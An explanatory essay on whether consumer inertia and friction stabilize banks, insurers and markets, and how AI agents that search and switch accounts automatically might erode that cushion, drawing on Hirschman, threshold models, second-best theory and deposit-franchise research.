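# Human friction and inertia as stabilizers, and what happens when AI agents remove them

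## What friction is and why it might keep systems steady

Friction, in economics, is the time, effort, attention or money it takes to get from wanting to do something to doing it. Examples include filling in a form, waiting on hold, comparing twenty tariffs and remembering that a contract ends in March. Economists usually treat friction as waste. A less common view is that some friction is useful, because a bank, insurer, employer or public office can plan around people who respond slowly, and has time to fix its mistakes before everyone reacts to them. Whether friction is useful has become a practical question now that AI software can do some of the comparing, applying and switching for people.

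### A savings account left for ten years

A saver puts £10,000 into an account with a good opening rate. The bank soon cuts the rate to 1% while a rival pays 4%, but the saver leaves the money where it is for ten years. If neither rate changes in that time, the saver ends up about £3,760 poorer than if they had moved the money at the start.

Several things could explain this. Search cost is the time it would take, perhaps an evening, to find out what other banks pay and what conditions they attach. Switching cost is the work and expense of moving to a new bank, such as identity checks, redirecting regular payments and perhaps a penalty for early withdrawal. Both are kinds of friction. Inertia is staying with the present choice when a better one is available, whatever the reason. Friction causes a good deal of inertia but not all of it, since a saver who knows the money could be moved with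 one tap may still put it off for ten years. Inertia is not always a mistake. On a balance of £200, the better rate is worth £6 a year, and hardly anyone should spend an evening to get that.

Loyalty is different again, in that a loyal saver could easily switch banks but stays because they feel attached to the one they have. The economist Albert Hirschman used the word more narrowly, for an attachment that holds customers back from leaving a firm that has become worse and makes them more likely to press it to improve. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, an article on how consumers respond to bad service, argues that most readers take "loyalty" to mean something else.

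These savers look the same to the bank because none of them moves their balance. But they would respond quite differently to software that did the searching and the paperwork. It would cut the search cost to almost nothing and the switching cost by some amount. It would leave loyalty alone, as long as the saver had told the software about it.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI and retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, put the money in low-interest accounts in the United Kingdom at £300 billion. *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Financial Times count that three big US banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. People keep some of that money at hand to pay bills. Much of the rest belongs to what economists call sleepy depositors, who do not shop for a better account in a given period.

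### Alert and inert customers

In this debate, a system is stable if it can absorb a shock without failing. A stable system can still be unfair or inefficient. For example, a bank that pays its oldest customers no interest may comfortably survive a financial shock at their expense.

The harm from an organisation's failure also depends on how easily it can be replaced. When a restaurant closes, another opens, and people can still get a meal. Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman in the Wall Street Journal, recalls that economists saw little reason to worry about organisations in decline, because in their models a new firm took the place of a bankrupt one. Hirschman, who had fought against Franco in Spain and later fled across the Pyrenees, found upheaval more frightening than they did. His worry seems more sensible than their lack of concern when the organisation is a bank or a benefits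 office, which nobody can replace quickly.

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how a firm in decline can recover when its customers either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). He argued that the effect of exit depends on how much revenue the firm loses. After a very small loss, managers do not react. After a moderate one, they have a reason to act and still have the means. After a large one, the firm fails before any remedy can take effect. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mix of alert and inert customers. Managers learn that something is wrong when the alert customers leave early, while the inert ones stay and keep paying, which gives the firm the time and money to fix the problem.

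An invented example shows how this works. A phone company with 100,000 customers botches a new billing system and needs six months to repair it. The managers pay no attention until 3,000 customers have gone, and the company cannot cover its fixed costs with fewer than 70,000. If one customer in a hundred is alert, the bills stay wrong indefinitely. If one in ten is alert, the company loses 10,000 customers, the managers notice, and the other 90,000 pay for the repair. If six in ten leave in the first month, the company fails with a fault that it could have fixed. Put generally, recovery requires

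m < a < f

where a is the share of customers who leave after a lapse, m is the smallest loss that gets the managers' attention, and f is the largest loss the company can survive. Friction keeps a below f. Hirschman saw what would happen without it: if every customer were a determined comparison shopper, he wrote, "disastrous instability" might follow, and firms would lose the chance to recover from occasional lapses.

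Hirschman himself noted several limits to the argument. It started from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly for years without any clamour for reform. The most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. The lost revenue did not push the managers to improve either, because the state made up the difference. Alert customers therefore help only if their leaving hurts the organization and somebody there is paying attention.

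Some later evidence on complaints comes from *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017), which used tweets to major US airlines as a measure of voice. Customers tweeted more when flights ran late, and the increase was greater where the airline operated a large share of the flights in that market. This fits the idea that people complain more where leaving is hard. If so, easy exit may reduce voice, and a firm learns less from a customer whose software quietly moves the account elsewhere than from one who writes an angry letter. The study does not test whether inert customers help a firm recover, which is the part of Hirschman's theory that matters most for friction.

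The theory also doesn't specify how much inertia is enough. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* notes, Hirschman declined to prescribe an ideal mix of responses. This is a serious gap because a market in which 95% of customers never look around could lose a lot of inertia and become healthier, while a market close to the upper limit could become unstable after a small change. The same inequality applies to both, and only measurement can show which case a market is in. The upper limit can also change, since a company with more cash in reserve can survive a bigger loss.

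### What an AI agent can do that a comparison website could not

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or a firm. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues imagine them searching, negotiating, and sending and receiving money for their owners.

A comparison website shows a table of rates, but the saver still has to remember to check it, choose a bank, and do most of the paperwork. The website reduces the effort of searching and leaves most of the other friction in place. An agent with the right permissions can check rates every day, judge whether moving the money is worthwhile under the saver's instructions, and carry out the transfer.

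Mills describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the software explains an account's features when asked. At the second, it compares savings products together with the user, and at the third it draws up a plan for switching and asks for preferences. At the fourth, it prepares the transfer and waits for approval. At the fifth, it acts within limits the user set beforehand and keeps a log. The step from the fourth level to the fifth is the important one for inertia, because the money can then move even if the saver does nothing.

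In July 2026 Mills found that most agents could not yet take actions in retail finance and had only patchy access to customers' data, but the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let American customers connect their own agents to trade according to set criteria. Companies launched consumer agents that autumn, including Meta's Muse. In response to Muse, The Investor (2026) asked in *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* how much of a household's money management would be left for people.

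There is reason to be cautious about how much friction agents will remove. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences, though many economists had expected it to do so by making search easier. One possible explanation is that people's time becomes more valuable as they become more productive, so they still give up as much by spending an hour searching. An agent avoids this problem because it can monitor for months, and try again after repeated failures, at far lower cost than a person. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect firms to respond by obscuring their prices in more elaborate ways, and they note that when products differ, easier search can even raise prices.

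### The thesis: slowness was holding something up

The case for worrying about the loss of friction has three steps. The first is that people designed banks, insurers, hiring departments and benefits offices when every customer, applicant and claimant was a person with limited time. A bank can fund twenty-five-year loans with deposits that customers may withdraw at any time, because on most days few of them do. An insurer can discount the first year because enough customers renew at full price. A benefits office can hire only enough staff to serve the people who apply, who may be far fewer than those entitled to benefits.

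The second step, that nobody designed this dependence or kept a record of it, is only partly true. A firm that charges long-standing customers more than new ones knows quite well what it earns from their inertia, and Hirschman described the cushion in print more than half a century ago. The claim is more defensible for the system as a whole. Each firm may know its own customers' habits, but nobody has a full account of which services would run short of money or staff if those habits changed everywhere at once.

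The third step is that agents that act continuously may spread faster than institutions can rebuild, which would leave a period in which friction no longer steadies the system and nothing has replaced it. A software update can reach millions of people in a day, while a bank needs years to change how it funds its loans, and a legislature may need longer to change how a benefit works.

The best-known popular statement of this is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 that its preface calls a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, agents run in the background without being asked, shop around for insurance every year, and ruin one company after another that had relied on its customers' habits. The memo is not evidence, but it explains the mechanism clearly. Mills gives a more cautious version under the name "hyper-switching". Some contributors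 to the review feared that agents able to move savings instantly would make banks more fragile. Mills adds that if deposits become easier to move, banks might have to pay more for funding and charge borrowers more to compensate, and over time some might merge. Mills also asks regulators to give particular attention to mutuals and credit unions, since businesses that depend on deposits might have to change how they work. The review presents all this as a possibility and did not assess how much consolidation to expect.

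Critics have mostly disputed the timing. Fortune (2026) reported a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that the CitriniResearch scenario got both basic macroeconomics and the pace of technology adoption wrong. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, argued that the idea that agents will move savers into better-paying accounts may be premature, but not by much. Since the third step compares two speeds, it could easily hold for savings accounts but not for health insurance.

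### The opposing thesis: friction is mostly a tax

But the customer inertia that cushions the bank also costs the saver with the forgotten account £3,760. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, treats the profits that banks would lose without this inertia as easy money. Even CitriniResearch, which is alarmed about what agents might bring down, describes the threatened businesses as "a giant rent-extraction layer on top of human limitations". A rent here is income a firm collects without having to earn it against competition.

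On this view, friction mainly protects incumbents. A newcomer with a better product gains little if nobody looks at it. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' errors. In their example, many people choose a phone plan that does not suit how they use the phone. An agent that chose correctly would end that source of profit. Customers would then switch to better offers, and producers would have more reason to improve their products than their marketing.

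Friction also hides bad practice. Hirschman's inert customers keep paying while a firm recovers, but also when it has no intention of recovering. He argued that some monopolies are glad to see their most demanding customers leave, because those who remain are easier to neglect, and he called the result "an exploitation of the poor by the lazy". Nigeria's railways did not improve despite having all the time and money they needed.

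People with free time, good eyesight and skill with numbers can avoid most of the costs that friction imposes on somebody with two jobs and a sick parent. Mills sees the greatest promise of agents in getting good results for people who lack the skill or time to monitor their own finances. But the benefit might not reach them. In the survey for the review, 45% of British adults saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. The people who gave these answers tended to be older and to have lower incomes. If they stay with their current providers while agents switch everyone else to better deals, firms could end up collecting the whole cost of inertia from the customers least able to afford it.

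Anyone who defends friction with Hirschman's argument has to show that the money inertia brings in pays for repairs. A firm that hands the money to shareholders in good years and fixes nothing in bad ones gives its customers no stability in return. Even where the money does buy stability, there may be a cheaper or fairer way to get it. A bank can hold more capital and an overloaded office can hire more staff, and people can see these costs and argue about who should bear them. But capital and staff take years to build up, so even someone who thinks the cushion inertia provides is unjust has reason to care how quickly it disappears.

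## How slow responses steady a system, and when they do not

Slow customers can protect an institution in four ways. Their delay gives it time to correct an error. They react at different times, which spreads out a shock. Customers who stay out of inertia provide income that helps absorb losses, and the effort of making a demand discourages weak ones. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions, and software could remove one while leaving the rest, so it makes little sense to ask whether friction in general is stabilizing.

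### Time to correct an error

Suppose a false rumour starts that a bank is in trouble. Customers check on their bank at random moments, at an average rate λ, and anyone who checks before the bank has corrected the rumour takes their money out. If the correction takes time T, the chance that a given customer has not yet checked is exp(−λT), so the share who act on the rumour is

1 − exp(−λT)

With one check a month and a correction after one day, λT is 1/30 and 3.3% of customers leave. With hourly checks and the same one-day correction, λT is 24 and practically all of them leave.

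The same formula gives the time the bank has to correct the rumour. If it can survive losing a share L of its customers, it has −ln(1 − L)/λ. For a bank that can survive a 10% loss, that is about three days when customers check monthly and about six minutes when they check hourly. Even if only 7% of customers use software that checks hourly and the other 93% still check monthly, a correction that takes a day comes slightly too late.

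The model assumes that everyone who sees the rumour believes it. If only one customer in twenty believes it, the bank cannot lose more than 5%, however often people check. Software that verified reports before acting on them could therefore make a fast system safer than a slow one. The model also assumes that customers check independently of one another and that withdrawing takes no time.

Stock markets already work at something like the faster speed. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a false headline spread that the White House might pause most of President Trump's tariffs for 90 days. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, the S&P 500 share index gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 and had lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. An anonymous X account with nearly a million followers had posted the headline by 10:13. According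 to PolitiFact's timeline, a CNBC correspondent reported the White House's denial twenty minutes later, at 10:33, which is a quick correction by most standards. Of savers who check once a month, about one in two thousand would see a rumour that lasted twenty minutes.

*Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (Axios, 2025) described the 8% swing as having little precedent, yet the index closed only 0.2% down. A share price can recover within the hour, but a bank that has sold assets at a loss to pay departing depositors cannot get those assets back. Delay is most useful when the response is hard to undo, and it helps only if someone uses the time to issue a correction that people believe.

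### Spreading a shock out

After a storm, an insurer receives 6,000 claims, and its staff can handle 300 a day. If customers file at their own pace over a month, about 200 claims arrive each day and nobody waits. If software files all 6,000 on the first morning, the last customer waits 20 days, although the total work is the same.

Spreading helps here because the insurer's limit is on work per day. It helps less when an institution's limit is on the total. A bank with cash for 10% of its deposits is in trouble once customers withdraw 15%, whether that takes a morning or a month, unless it can raise more cash in the meantime. Spreading also depends on people having their own reasons for acting when they do, and agents that share a model or a data source may lack such separate reasons.

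Differences between people matter in another way when people watch one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. He placed it at the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Take ten customers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The customer with threshold 0 leaves unprompted. That prompts the customer with threshold 1 to leave, and those two departures prompt the customer with threshold 2. Three have now left, but the next customer needs to see four go, so the cascade stops. Now suppose leaving becomes easier, so every threshold above zero falls by one. The thresholds are then 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and all ten customers leave. Making it slightly easier to leave has raised the firm's loss from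 three customers to ten, even though nobody's opinion of the firm has changed.

Mixed thresholds do not always protect a group. Granovetter imagined a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a single instigator sets off everyone else. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the instigator would act alone. The average threshold in the two groups is almost identical, so measuring how nervous customers are on average would not distinguish them.

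Such a gap is also unreliable protection for a firm whose customers mostly want to leave, if those customers are even a little erratic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to each person's behavior and found that the outcome became less sensitive to the exact thresholds in the group, and so more predictable. Among the ten customers, for example, one of the two with threshold 5 might leave on a whim after the cascade has stopped at three. That makes four departures, which is enough to set off the customer with threshold 4, and the rest then follow.

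### Income from the inert, and effort as a filter

The income cushion can disappear without any rumour or shock. If 50,000 customers each overpay by £8 a month because they never compare prices, the firm collects an extra £4.8 million a year. If half of them then let software handle the renewal, the firm loses £2.4 million of that a year, but its office rent stays the same.

Hirschman's argument holds only if inert customers keep paying when a firm gets into trouble, because their money funds the repairs. This is doubtful, since bad news about the firm may prompt those customers to leave. The problem is especially acute for banks, because the value of their deposit franchise (what they earn by paying depositors less than the market rate) depends on the same people whose withdrawals could make them fail.

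Effort filters out people who would gain too little from a request to bother making it. Suppose 1,000 people would value a reply from a company's complaints team at £5 and another 100 would value it at £200. If filling in the complaint form takes time worth £20 to each person, only the 100 will complain, and the staff can concentrate on them. If an AI agent fills in the form for free, all 1,100 will complain.

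But the filter sorts people by how much they want a reply only if the form is about equally hard for everyone to fill in. If half of the hundred serious complainants are ill or read with difficulty, and filling in the form is as much of a burden to them as paying £250, the company never hears from fifty of the people it most needed to help. Benefits offices face the same problem with much more at stake.

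### Why removing one friction can make things worse

Economists have a general argument against assuming that less friction is always better. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that if at least one departure from ideal conditions in an economy cannot be fixed, meeting the remaining conditions one at a time may lower welfare as easily as raise it.

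*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) reproduces Lancaster's account of an example with three industries. One is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly whose price the government sets. The best price for the government to set is generally somewhat higher than the cost of producing one more unit, which is the textbook price. Because the other monopoly is overpriced, the textbook price would draw too many buyers to the regulated product.

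In banking, the distortion that remains might be the twenty-five-year loan. If depositors become faster while loans stay slow, removing one friction worsens the mismatch between them. By the same reasoning, agents can help in a market where sellers already reprice by the minute and buyers check prices once a year, because faster buyers would narrow the gap.

Lipsey rejected the claim, sometimes based on the theory, that every imperfection should be left alone. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), he called the theorem a purely negative result, which shows that policymakers should not apply ideal rules piecemeal but leaves open what they should do instead. He was arguing against the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who held that a policymaker who knows too little should follow the ideal rules anyway. Lipsey replied that Ng's proof works only if the economy starts out ideal.

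Lipsey argued that when an economy starts away from its best setting, a small change made in ignorance does harm on average. Suppose welfare is minus the square of the distance from the best setting, and the present setting is three units away. One step in the right direction gains 5 (from −9 to −4), and one step in the wrong direction loses 7 (from −9 to −16). With even odds, the average result is a loss of 1. The argument applies equally to adding or removing friction without knowing which would help. It is of little help with AI agents, because customers can adopt them without any policymaker choosing a direction. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole theory as filling imaginary boxes.

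In *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*, De Long and Summers (1986) ran simulations with overlapping wage contracts and realistic numbers, and found that greater price flexibility might well enlarge the swings in US output. Economists usually expect flexible prices to absorb shocks, because people with less money to spend can still buy about as much as before if prices fall quickly. De Long and Summers accepted that lower prices raise output, but argued that the expectation of falling prices reduces it. A loan at 4% costs a borrower 4% in real terms if prices are steady and roughly 7% if they are about to fall by 3%, so firms and households that expect prices to fall put off borrowing and spending. The result depends on the central bank not cutting interest rates enough to make up for the falling prices.

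The historical support is weaker. In *The Changing Cyclical Variability of Economic Activity in the United States*, DeLong and Summers (1984) suggested that stickier prices helped steady the American economy after the Second World War. But they also credited government stabilizers and easier private credit, so the effect of prices is hard to isolate. In *Price-Level "Flexibility" and the Coming of the New Deal*, part of a later exchange about the Depression, they conceded that a critic of their account of the 1933 National Industrial Recovery Act had a point. They added that if they were writing the 1986 paper again, they would put more stress on Roosevelt's abandonment of deflationary policy.

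Debt makes falling prices more dangerous. Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, described a "paradox of flexibility" in an economy where borrowers suddenly have to pay down what they owe. A household that earns $50,000 and owes $100,000 has debt equal to 2 years' income. If wages and prices fall by 2%, its debt rises to 2.04 years' income. If they fall by 10%, the debt rises to 2.22 years' income and the household has to cut its spending much more. Savers do not make up for the lost spending, because the interest rate is already at zero and cannot fall further to encourage them to spend. The model assumes that debts are fixed in money terms, that borrowers cannot borrow more, and that the central bank cannot cut rates further.

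Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Schoenle (2014) revisited the question with a modern model in *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*. They found that for demand shocks, flexibility destabilizes output only if the central bank moves interest rates less than one-for-one with inflation. They called this condition "quite special" because the Federal Reserve did not usually behave this way after World War II, though the condition holds when rates are stuck at zero. For supply shocks, such as a change in productivity, more flexibility always made output less stable.

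They then estimated a larger model on American data from 1966 to 2004 and asked what would have happened if prices had moved freely. The standard deviation of annual output growth rose from 2.2 percentage points to 2.9 with flexible prices, and to 4.4 when wages were flexible too. De Long and Summers had found a similar result for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, demand shocks caused the added instability, while flexibility helped with supply shocks. The similar results are less reassuring than they look because the causes differ between the two models.

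This work studies how fast prices and wages move. It does not include customers changing banks or claimants filling in forms, so it cannot be used to estimate how much inertia a savings market needs. It does show that faster adjustment is not always steadier. The result depends on the kind of shock and on whether someone, here the central bank, can respond strongly enough.

### When delay does the damage

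Delay holds back true warnings as well as false rumours. If a bank is badly run, depositors who check once a month keep funding its mistakes without putting pressure on its managers. A hidden loss of £1 million that grows by 5% a month reaches £1.16 million after three months and £3.2 million after two years.

Whether delay is worth having therefore depends partly on how many alarms are false. Let q be the share of false alarms, S the damage that delay prevents in each of those, and C the extra damage it allows when the alarm is true. Delay pays if

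qS > (1 − q)C

Suppose a needless bank failure would cost £500 million and discovering a real problem late would cost an extra £50 million. Delay is worthwhile if more than one alarm in eleven is false. If late discovery would also cost £500 million, delay is worthwhile only if more than half the alarms are false. People who disagree about friction in banking may simply be assuming different proportions of false alarms.

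Delay can also cause swings. Farmers have to decide how much to produce before they know what price they will get. In the cobweb model of farm prices, they expect last year's price to continue. A bad harvest raises the price, so farmers produce more for the following year. The price then falls, they cut back, and it rises again. Each year's deviation from the normal price is −k times the previous year's deviation, where k is large if farmers respond strongly to prices and buyers respond weakly.

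Say the normal price is 100 and a poor harvest pushes it to 120. With k = 0.8, the next three prices are 84, 113 and 90, and the swings die out. With k = 1.2, they are 76, 129 and 65, and the swings grow. So the delay in production does harm when farmers respond too strongly to old information. An agent that made farmers react more strongly to last year's price would make the cycle worse if pigs still took as long to raise, but an agent that predicted next year's price correctly would end it.

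Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler objected to the model in 1935, arguing that pig farmers consider the prices of several years. If the farmers in the example expect the average of the last two years' prices, then even with k = 1.2 the sequence after 120 runs 88, 95, 110, 97, and the swings shrink. Slow-changing expectations can therefore stabilize a market that slow production has destabilized. In a 1989 laboratory study, groups of five people traded for thirty periods under conditions where the simple model predicts growing swings. Their prices settled, although they varied more than in the version where the model predicts stability.

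*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports a related experiment with language models in place of people. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for fifty rounds, and their average forecast largely determined the actual price, whose equilibrium was 60. In a market like the farm one, a high forecast lowers the price. If all six forecast 70, the price comes out near 50, so the error is immediately clear. In a market like the stock market, a high forecast raises the price. If all six forecast 70, the price comes out at about 69.5, so the forecast appears accurate even though the price is well above equilibrium.

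The models converged quickly in the farm-like market, with some oscillation, and more slowly in the speculative one. People in the original experiments showed the same broad difference, and their speculative markets often formed bubbles. Both models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The design is more useful because the two markets had the same pace and participants and differed only in their feedback. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's, which suggests that uneven reactions would do less to spread out shocks among such agents.

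### A test for useful friction

A friction should be called stabilizing only if someone can name the failure it prevents and show that the failure would probably happen without it. In the delay model, a bank that can survive a 10% loss benefits from customers checking monthly rather than hourly only if correcting a rumour takes between six minutes and three days. A bank that can correct the rumour in five minutes survives even if customers check hourly. If the correction takes a month, 63% of the monthly checkers will have acted on the rumour by then, which is more than the bank can survive.

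For a delay to steady a system, somebody must also use the time or money it provides for something useful, and true warnings must still get through. Suppose a bank holds unusually large withdrawals for a day while its staff check for fraud and its regulator looks at the accounts. The hold has a purpose and an end, and depositors can still leave if the bank turns out to be bad. A gym that lets people join online but accepts cancellations only by post is different. Nobody corrects anything while the letter is on its way, and a gym is unlikely to face anything like a bank run. The gym may well depend on the income, but a business can come to depend on any overcharge. To defend the delay as stabilizing, the gym would have to show that the money keeps a sound business going through temporary trouble.

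The saver who left £10,000 at 1% for ten years is a mixed case. If an agent had moved the money after a month's notice, the wait would have cost the saver about £25 instead of £3,760, and the bank would still have had far longer than three days to answer a rumour. But the bank would have lost the income from the other nine years and eleven months.

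## Why bank deposits stay put and what that is worth

Banks that fund long loans with deposits need most depositors to leave their money where it is. They also need depositors to accept interest rates that rise far less than market rates, because borrowers with fixed-rate loans pay no more when market rates rise. AI agents could change both habits.

### A long loan paid for with short deposits

Suppose a bank lends $100 at a fixed 3.5% and pays for the loan with a $100 deposit. Staff, branches and payment systems cost $1.20 a year. The bank's deposit beta, the share of a rise in market interest rates that it passes on to depositors, is 0.3. When the market rate is 1%, the bank pays the depositor 0.3% and makes $2.00 a year. When the market rate rises to 5%, the bank pays 1.5% and still makes $0.80 a year. If it had to pay the depositor the full 5%, it would lose $2.70 a year for as long as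 the loan lasted.

The bank would also lose money if the depositor left. It could borrow a replacement $100 at 5%, which is more than the loan earns, or sell the loan for less than $100, since a buyer can now get 5% elsewhere. The bank can cover a few departures with the new deposits and loan repayments that regularly come in, but it cannot cope if most of its depositors leave while most of its loans have years to run.

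This arrangement came under strain when the Federal Reserve raised short-term rates by nearly five percentage points in the year to March 2023. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2025) estimates the implied loss on US banks' long-term loans and securities at $1.7 trillion, against equity of $2.2 trillion. Yet bank shares held up until Silicon Valley Bank failed that month, because investors were counting on income from deposits. With a deposit beta of about 0.4, the historical average, banks went from earning nothing on the gap between market and deposit rates to earning about 3%. On $17 trillion of deposits, this added $510 billion a year, enough to recover the losses in just over three years if the depositors stayed.

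### What a deposit is worth to a bank

Drechsler and colleagues give the present value of the deposit franchise, the profit from paying depositors less than the market rate, as

DF = D[(1 − β)r − c]/(r + δ)

Here D is the amount of deposits, β is the deposit beta, r is the market interest rate (in practice a long-term one), c is the yearly cost of serving each dollar of deposits, and δ is the run-off rate, the share of existing deposits that leave each year in normal times. The top of the fraction is a year's profit: the bank pays depositors βr, keeps the other (1 − β)r and spends c. Dividing by the bottom converts a stream of such profits into a value today. The bottom includes r because later profits are worth less today, and δ because fewer of today's deposits will remain to earn them.

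For $100 of deposits, with r at 4% and c at 1.2%, the formula gives these values:

| Deposit beta | Run-off rate | Value of the franchise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | $11.43 |
| 0.6 | 10% | $2.86 |
| 0.3 | 30% | $4.71 |
| 0.6 | 30% | $1.18 |

Doubling the beta cuts the deposit's value by three-quarters, while tripling the run-off rate cuts it by a little under three-fifths. An agent that moves money to a better account raises the run-off rate, and if the bank pays more to keep the money, its beta rises. At a beta of 0.7 the yearly profit is zero, and above that the bank would be better off without the deposit.

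Drechsler and colleagues calculate that the deposit franchise of all US commercial banks was worth $1.5 trillion at the end of 2022, using a beta of 0.4 and the other numbers from the table's first row. A year earlier, when the long-term rate was 1.5%, it was worth about minus $0.45 trillion because the gap between market and deposit rates did not cover the running costs. The franchise therefore gains value when rates rise, while long-term loans lose value, and the two changes roughly offset each other.

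The result depends heavily on δ. Drechsler and colleagues assume that future customers add no value beyond what the bank pays to attract them. If a bank could replace every departing customer for free, δ would effectively be zero, and the $100 deposit in the first row would be worth $40. Banks record how fast deposits leave, but the public filings that researchers use don't include this data.

### How many depositors are asleep

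Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, estimated how much of the franchise exists because people rarely shop for a bank. Their latest revision uses records of account openings and closures at more than 900 banks. Only 5–15% of depositors open a new account in a given year, and more accounts close because the owner moved or died than because the owner found a better rate. In the earlier September 2025 version, which covered 12 million accounts at 89 banks and credit unions, business accounts and large accounts turned over faster, and elderly people's accounts turned over more slowly.

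In the model, each depositor is either awake or asleep in a given period. Awake depositors compare banks on interest and service and choose the one they like best. The others leave their money where it is. The model does not distinguish between people who are not paying attention and people who find switching too much trouble, although an agent might help one group more than the other.

A bank in this model chooses between what economists call investing and harvesting. It can invest by offering a good rate now to win awake depositors who will later fall asleep, or harvest by paying its sleepy depositors little and accepting that it will win few new ones. Suppose an extra half-point of interest would attract $100 million in new deposits. A bank with $10 billion of sleepy deposits would have to pay an extra $50 million a year on deposits it already has, so it will probably harvest. A bank with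 $200 million would pay only $1 million more and has good reason to invest. Once the large banks are harvesting, the small ones can win customers without paying much either.

Egan and colleagues estimated that about 94% of depositors are inactive each year. After a talk by Sunderam, one of the researchers, the blogger aritang put the larger sample at 58 million accounts. Aritang objected that the records come mainly from small institutions. Customers of JPMorgan or Bank of America tend to be younger, more urban and more comfortable with digital banking. The objection is fair, but the September version of the paper also estimated inactivity from how closely each bank's deposits in a county tracked the previous year's, after allowing for differences in branch quality. The two methods gave similar results.

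People become somewhat more active when they have more to gain. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, a rise of one percentage point in short-term rates cuts the inactive share by 0.4 points. A five-point rise would take it from 94% to 92%. The share of people shopping around would then grow by a third, from 6% to 8%.

The latest revision attributes 57% of the average bank's franchise value to depositors' inattention. The rest would remain if every depositor were attentive, because attentive depositors still prefer some banks to others. NBER's *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* estimates that the franchise value of US banks would have been about $600 billion in 2022 if every depositor had been attentive. In the September version, the average markup that banks earn on deposits falls from 0.68 percentage points to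 0.32 when all depositors are attentive.

Banks with worse service benefit more from sleepy customers. Sleepiness accounted for 62% of franchise value at a bank in the bottom quarter for service, and for about 52% at one on the edge of the top quarter. This supports the view that inertia protects incumbents that do not deserve it.

But sleepiness also kept banks safer. In the September version, Egan and colleagues estimated that if all depositors at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were awake, the banks' probability of default would rise by about 10 percentage points in normal times and by more than 20 during the rate rises of 2022 and 2023. The latest revision still finds that sleepiness significantly reduced default probabilities in the 2023 turmoil. These "risk-neutral" probabilities usually exceed the true ones because they give extra weight to bad outcomes, as investors do when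 they price a bank's debt. The calculation also converts lost franchise value directly into default risk. A bank that expected the change could first raise capital or make shorter loans, so the estimates fit a sudden awakening better than a gradual one.

### What banking apps did

No country has had a banking system in which every depositor pays close attention to their savings, but banking apps made it much easier to move money at some banks than at others. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, used this difference to study what they call walks, in which deposits gradually leave banks as interest rates rise. Some of the banks with apps also offer brokerage, so a customer can move savings into a money market fund from home.

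In the August 2025 revision of their paper, Koont and colleagues found that a rise of 4.25 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's policy rate, roughly the increase of 2022, lowered deposit growth by 7.2% at banks without an app. At banks with one, it lowered deposit growth by 10.6% to 16.6%, depending on how they defined a digital bank. Digital banks also had to pay more to keep their deposits, with deposit betas (the share of a rate rise passed on to depositors) of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.23 at the other banks.

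Apps seem to have made depositors more responsive, and agents might well do the same. If apps only drew restless customers away from other banks, those banks would become more stable, and the county's total outflows should be no larger than before. But Koont and colleagues found larger outflows in counties with more digital banks. This held when they predicted each county's digital banks from those already operating there in 2009, before mobile banking took off.

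Koont and colleagues also cite research by Lu, Song and Zeng, who found that customers shift money between accounts more actively as payment technology improves. Egan and colleagues found that accounts set up for online banking turned over less than others, partly because online customers do not need a new bank when they move house. The two findings can both be true, because counting closed accounts would miss a saver who keeps an account open for twenty years but transfers nearly all the money out of it whenever rates rise.

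Koont and colleagues' estimate of how much apps reduce the value of a bank's deposit franchise has shrunk with each draft. In 2023, they wrote that the franchise was worth 40% less at a bank with an app and brokerage than at a traditional one. By June 2024, they put the difference at 14–22%. In the 2025 revision, they call the effect ambiguous, because apps also make deposits cheaper to serve. If these costs fall by about 20%, going digital raises the franchise's value only while the policy rate is below 3%. If costs eventually fall by 60–70%, as industry estimates suggest, going digital raises the value at any rate below 6.2%.

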